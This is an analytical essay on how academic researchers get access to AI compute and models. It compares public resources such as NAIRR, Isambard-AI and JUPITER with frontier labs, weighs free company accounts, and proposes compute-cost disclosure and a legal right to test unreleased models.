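The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) offers American researchers and teachers free use of government-funded computers and services donated by companies. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

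Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list the pilot's machines. Leaving out older chips, they have 1,360 H100s or close relatives. If each team uses its allocation for a year, the average share is:

- 900 teams ÷ 2.5 years = 360 teams a year
- 1,360 chips ÷ 360 teams = 3.8 chips per team

At $2 per chip-hour, 3.8 chips for a year are worth about $66,000. Most teams probably get less, because other researchers use some of the same machines through ACCESS, a separate NSF programme. Allen and Taufer point out that the current funding for ACCESS ends in 2027.

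Applying is fairly easy. A proposal is under three pages long, and at least two reviewers assess it. Applicants hear back within three months, then wait one to three weeks for their accounts. The project must involve AI, finish within 12 months and make its results public. Groups that only want to test a machine can apply for a smaller allocation and get a decision in two weeks.

A team with 3.8 chips can train small models, but it can't run the largest open-weight ones, such as Kimi K3, which needs 32 H100s in Hyperstack's set-up. A computing centre could keep one copy running for all its users with about 2% of the pilot's H100s.

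The pilot also offers some access to released models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among its partners. But companies can pause their contributions, as Nvidia, Amazon and Google had done with their cloud services by January 2026. Companies also sit on the committee that matches successful proposals to machines, although applicants who want only government resources can hide their proposals from the companies.

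The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026). In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center to turn it into a permanent service. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). They will run a single web portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award does not pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

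In 2023, a federal task force had proposed a much larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years. Congress had still not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF opened the competition for the operations center in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

NSF's largest new machine is Horizon, at TACC in Austin, which opened to early users on November 17. Its first phase has 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (TACC, *Opening The Future of Science*, 2026), equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. TACC supports 3,000 projects and about 40,000 users a year (Schopf, *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, 2026). If all those projects shared Horizon equally, each would have the equivalent of 3.3 H100s. Academics as a whole gain less than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because Horizon is meant to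 replace older NSF machines.

NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre, offers AI projects up to 10,000 hours on machines with four A100s each. That is 40,000 chip-hours, enough for 23 training runs of a model the size of Pythia-1B. A group could use this time for the controlled pretraining experiments that academics often skip.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource has two main machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are similar to the H100, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. According to the OECD, the government has committed over £350 million to them by 2030. The government is also spending £36 million to make Dawn six times as powerful (techUK, *UK AI Innovation boost as government invests £36m*, 2026).

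British academics can apply for a small or a large allocation of computing time, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The small one is up to 10,000 chip-hours over at most three months, enough to run between four and five chips continuously for three months. The large one is 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours over six or 12 months, for work in government priority areas such as fusion and medical research.

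The largest allocation equals 160 chips for a year and would cost $2.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. It provides half the chip-hours DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. Very few groups can get that much, since Isambard-AI could supply only 34 such allocations a year if it did nothing else. The allocation includes no money for staff, so a group needs another grant to pay engineers.

The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. It has bought 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories", but their free support is for start-ups and other small companies, not academic groups.

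The main route to supercomputers for scientists who use AI is EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Experts review proposals after each of six deadlines a year, and successful applicants get six months of access, starting within a month of the deadline. EuroHPC JU awards access in the order proposals arrive, and high demand can make some machines unavailable. Its regular route gives a full year of access, but a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals, and access can take up to four months to begin.

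### How the public machines compare with one lab

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The table divides that number by the size of each public resource, counting a GH200 as one H100 and a Blackwell as 2.5.

| Public resource | H100-equivalents | How many times more OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, H100s and close relatives | 1,360 | 1,250 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 310 |
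| Horizon, first phase | 10,000 | 170 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 70 |
| All four together | 41,000 | 42 |

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, which left its researchers with about 21 times as much as all four resources combined. The ratio is probably higher now, because OpenAI has kept buying compute.

Public computing is growing too slowly to catch up. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public compute until 2030 and expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Even if all of that expansion happens between 2026 and 2030, the resource will grow only about 2.1-fold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025. At $1.30 to the pound, Anthropic spent £2 billion on compute about every 24 days in the third quarter.

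Public machines can still be useful without matching a frontier lab. An average share of the NAIRR pilot or Horizon, or a small British allocation, provides three to five good chips. A typical academic AI researcher has about four, so such an allocation roughly doubles what an ordinary group can do. The largest allocations let a few groups train models that no university department could afford to train.

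### Free accounts from AI companies

AI companies can reach far more researchers than governments do, but they give each one much less. In July 2026, OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 researchers through 2027. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators, and everyone got a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). For a full group of five, that was worth about $12,000 at list price.

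Collaborators counted towards the 100,000, so the offer might have reached only 20,000 groups. It was also limited to universities with high research activity (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*), which left out many of the poorest institutions. By August 10, OpenAI had over 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, for the first 10,000 places. It decided to hold a lottery.

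On November 16, OpenAI doubled the target to 200,000 researchers but reduced what new participants get. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it announced 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, each covering ChatGPT Plus for the recipient and two collaborators. Plus costs $20 a month, so each grant is worth $720 a year. All 150,000 seats would cost $36 million a year at list price, a little more than twice the cost of the effort that settled Navier–Stokes. People with earlier grants keep their original terms.

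The seats last up to 12 months, and collaborators who join late don't get extra time. Applicants must be faculty members or postdocs who have published in the past three years in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science or engineering, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. By default, OpenAI does not train on their data, but it may study how they use ChatGPT and publish the findings in aggregate.

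On August 27, Anthropic began offering discounted Claude Team seats to an initial 10,000 scientists, with up to 25 seats per research group. Standard seats, normally $20 a month, are free for a year. Premium seats allow five times as much use and cost $15 a month instead of $100. After 12 months, the plan renews automatically at the price then in effect unless the group cancels (Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026)). For a professor with three doctoral students and two postdocs, Premium seats would cost $1,080 for the first year and, at the current normal price, $7,200 for the next.

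Running thousands of automated tests on a fixed version of a model usually takes an API, so neither company's free seats are much use for it. Anthropic's discount excludes the API, but scientists can apply separately for API credits, which were worth up to $20,000 in 2025, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, $20,000 would pay for 20 to 200 attempts at open problems like those OpenAI tried in October.

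Google mainly gives credits too. Academics can apply for up to $5,000 of Google Cloud computing and for free API access to its Gemini models. Google has also committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits to researchers in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI (Google Cloud (2026)).

A free account also helps researchers whose university won't let them charge a subscription to a grant. The same rule could block a $15 Premium seat as well as a $200 subscription.

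### Does free access make scientists dependent?

OpenAI cut the offer for new participants from Pro to Plus less than four months after announcing it, so a group that planned its work around the July terms could easily have received less than it expected. Companies can also influence what scientists work on by choosing which questions to support. Anthropic first gave credits for a broad range of scientific projects, but in July it announced calls on particular themes, starting with rare diseases (Anthropic, 2026). The reason was sensible, as Anthropic had found that projects went better when several groups worked on related questions.

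Academics have lost free access entirely before. Twitter began giving them free access to large amounts of its data in 2021 and withdrew it in 2023. Researchers who studied Twitter couldn't get the data elsewhere, and the company's cheapest comparable package reportedly cost $42,000 a month.

Most users of AI are in a better position than those researchers. A chemist who loses a free ChatGPT account can switch to Claude or Gemini, download an open-weight model, or pay $20 a month. Prices for a given level of capability are also falling. *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026) argues that OpenAI can give access away because inference has become cheaper. If so, the same trend will make it cheaper for a university to replace that access.

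Many scientists evidently find the tools useful. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of the scientists it studied had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The figures are OpenAI's own, and people who already use ChatGPT are likely to think well of it. Still, a scientist who refuses a free account for fear of losing it later gives up a year of help and gains little.

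Dependence is a more serious problem for researchers who study the models themselves. Someone who wants to know whether Claude behaves safely can't study Gemini instead, and may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the company that provides their access. These researchers also get the least from the free accounts. As Axios reports, many of them need a model's parameters and training data, which the offer doesn't include. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the parameters helps prevent misuse.

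Public money would help these researchers more than free accounts would. If a government paid for their API use at the normal price, no company could punish criticism by withdrawing free access, though it could still close an account. Publicly funded computers would be even better for studying open-weight models, because no company can withdraw those models.

### Could frontier AI work like a telescope?

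Astronomers share telescopes that no university could build alone. To use the James Webb Space Telescope, they submit proposals once a year, and panels of other astronomers rank the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. For the year beginning in July 2025, astronomers asked for about nine times as many hours as were available.

Particle physicists share the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by joining collaborations such as ATLAS, whose members run a detector and analyse its data together, rather than by booking time on the machine. The member states of CERN, which operates the LHC, pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Smaller accelerators that produce X-rays for chemists and biologists work more like telescopes. Panels award time to the best proposals, and scientists who publish their results usually pay nothing, while companies that want to keep their results secret pay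 for their time.

Public supercomputing already works much like this. TACC describes the facility that houses Horizon as on a par with the Webb telescope (TACC's *Horizon*). NSF is paying for the facility through the process it uses for other major scientific facilities and plans to operate it for decades, according to TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility*.

The comparison is limited because AI chips don't last as long as a space telescope. Webb cost about $10 billion, launched in 2021 and has enough fuel for more than 20 years. Under the depreciation rule that Cottier and colleagues used, a $100 chip is worth $20 after five years and 16 cents after 20. Governments could keep a data centre's building and staff for decades, but they would have to buy new chips every few years. A large data centre also costs more to build, since Webb's $10 billion would buy only about a quarter of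 a one-gigawatt facility.

The other difference is that private companies own the best models. A government can buy the same chips as OpenAI, but it can't install GPT-6.2 Astra on them unless OpenAI agrees. A shared facility would have to run open-weight models or train its own.

The public sector could realistically train its own models. Isambard-AI could repeat DeepSeek V3's final run in about three weeks if it did nothing else, and JUPITER could do it in about five days. Isambard-AI would need three to six months if it also ran earlier experiments in the same proportion to the final run as MiniMax and Z.ai did. Swiss universities and their national computing centre have already shown that public institutions can do this kind of work. In 2025 they released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and methods.

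A public model could be very useful to academics who study how models learn, even if it were two years behind the frontier. Apertus was not a frontier model, and a repeat of DeepSeek V3 would not be one either. But these academics need to see the training data and be able to change it, and no frontier lab offers them that.

A facility would need an agreement with a lab to offer scientists the strongest model. If OpenAI set aside 1% of the chips it had at the end of 2025, outside scientists would get 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horizon's first phase, and could run models that no public machine has. An independent panel could choose the projects, but OpenAI would still own the models and could end the arrangement.

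### Stating what a result cost

Disclosure is much cheaper than building a supercomputer. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with the University of Lille, proposes that every mathematical paper include a "resources disclosure", a paragraph on what the author had available for the work. In her own example, she reports that she has no professional AI account. She has a permanent position, but not in the country where her family lives, so she holds a temporary one and supports herself with a competitive scholarship.

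Tumpach argues that mathematicians have always needed more than a pen and paper. They need time, a stable income, a library and help with grant applications, and now they also need good AI models. In her view, resources can even make up for a lack of good ideas, because someone with enough resources can have students or AI agents generate ideas.

Disclosing authors' resources and personal circumstances would help a hiring committee compare candidates fairly. The committee could take into account that one candidate had 100 AI agents while another had a heavy teaching load and no AI account. But committees might instead treat a large budget as a sign of success, as many already do with grants. Some authors may also not want to describe their finances or family life to every reader.

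A narrower disclosure would cover only the computation:

- the exact model and version, and whether anyone else can use it
- the number of problems and attempts, including failures
- the tokens or chip-hours used, and what they cost at list price
- who paid, including any free account or credits
- the hours people spent on prompting and checking

With these facts, readers could calculate the cost per success and decide whether to try something similar. For OpenAI's ten results in August, knowing the number of problems tried would have been enough to calculate the cost per solution.

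Most authors report less than this, and often leave out even the number of chips. Journals and conferences could require the information before they accept a paper. But they have little power over a lab that publishes on its own website, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof. Referees also usually can't check whether the numbers are right.

Disclosing costs also doesn't give anyone more compute. A doctoral student who reads that a proof cost $15 million learns why she couldn't have found it the same way, but she still doesn't have the money to try.

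### A legal right to test unreleased models

A lab that discloses its failures is still reporting on itself. A law could go further and require labs to let independent researchers test their unreleased models.

The EU already has something similar for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the outcome and can protect the data. A platform can object if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it doesn't choose the researchers.

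The EU's AI Act is weaker in this respect. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help, but it gives academics no right to apply for access. The Act also applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only internally.

A right to test unreleased models would need a fast procedure. NAIRR applicants wait up to three months for approval, but OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for only about six weeks before its release. With a wait as long as NAIRR's, researchers might get access to a model after the public did. A regulator could solve this by approving a pool of researchers in advance. They could then work on the lab's own machines, so the parameters would never leave the company.

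Such researchers could measure how often a model solves problems it hasn't seen, how often it produces convincing wrong proofs, and what each attempt costs. They could not determine whether OpenAI's model had learned from Buckmaster's drafts unless the law also covered training data and access logs. They also could not publish some findings, such as a working attack on widely used cryptography.

The right would also do little for scientists who want to use an unreleased model in their own research. A chemist who isn't testing the model would still have to wait until the lab released it.

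The law would also have to specify who pays. A fair test of a claim like October's could use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. If researchers had to pay for them, only rich universities could use the right. The lab could supply the tokens below list price, but the law would then have to set the number of tokens, or the lab could limit the test by supplying too few.
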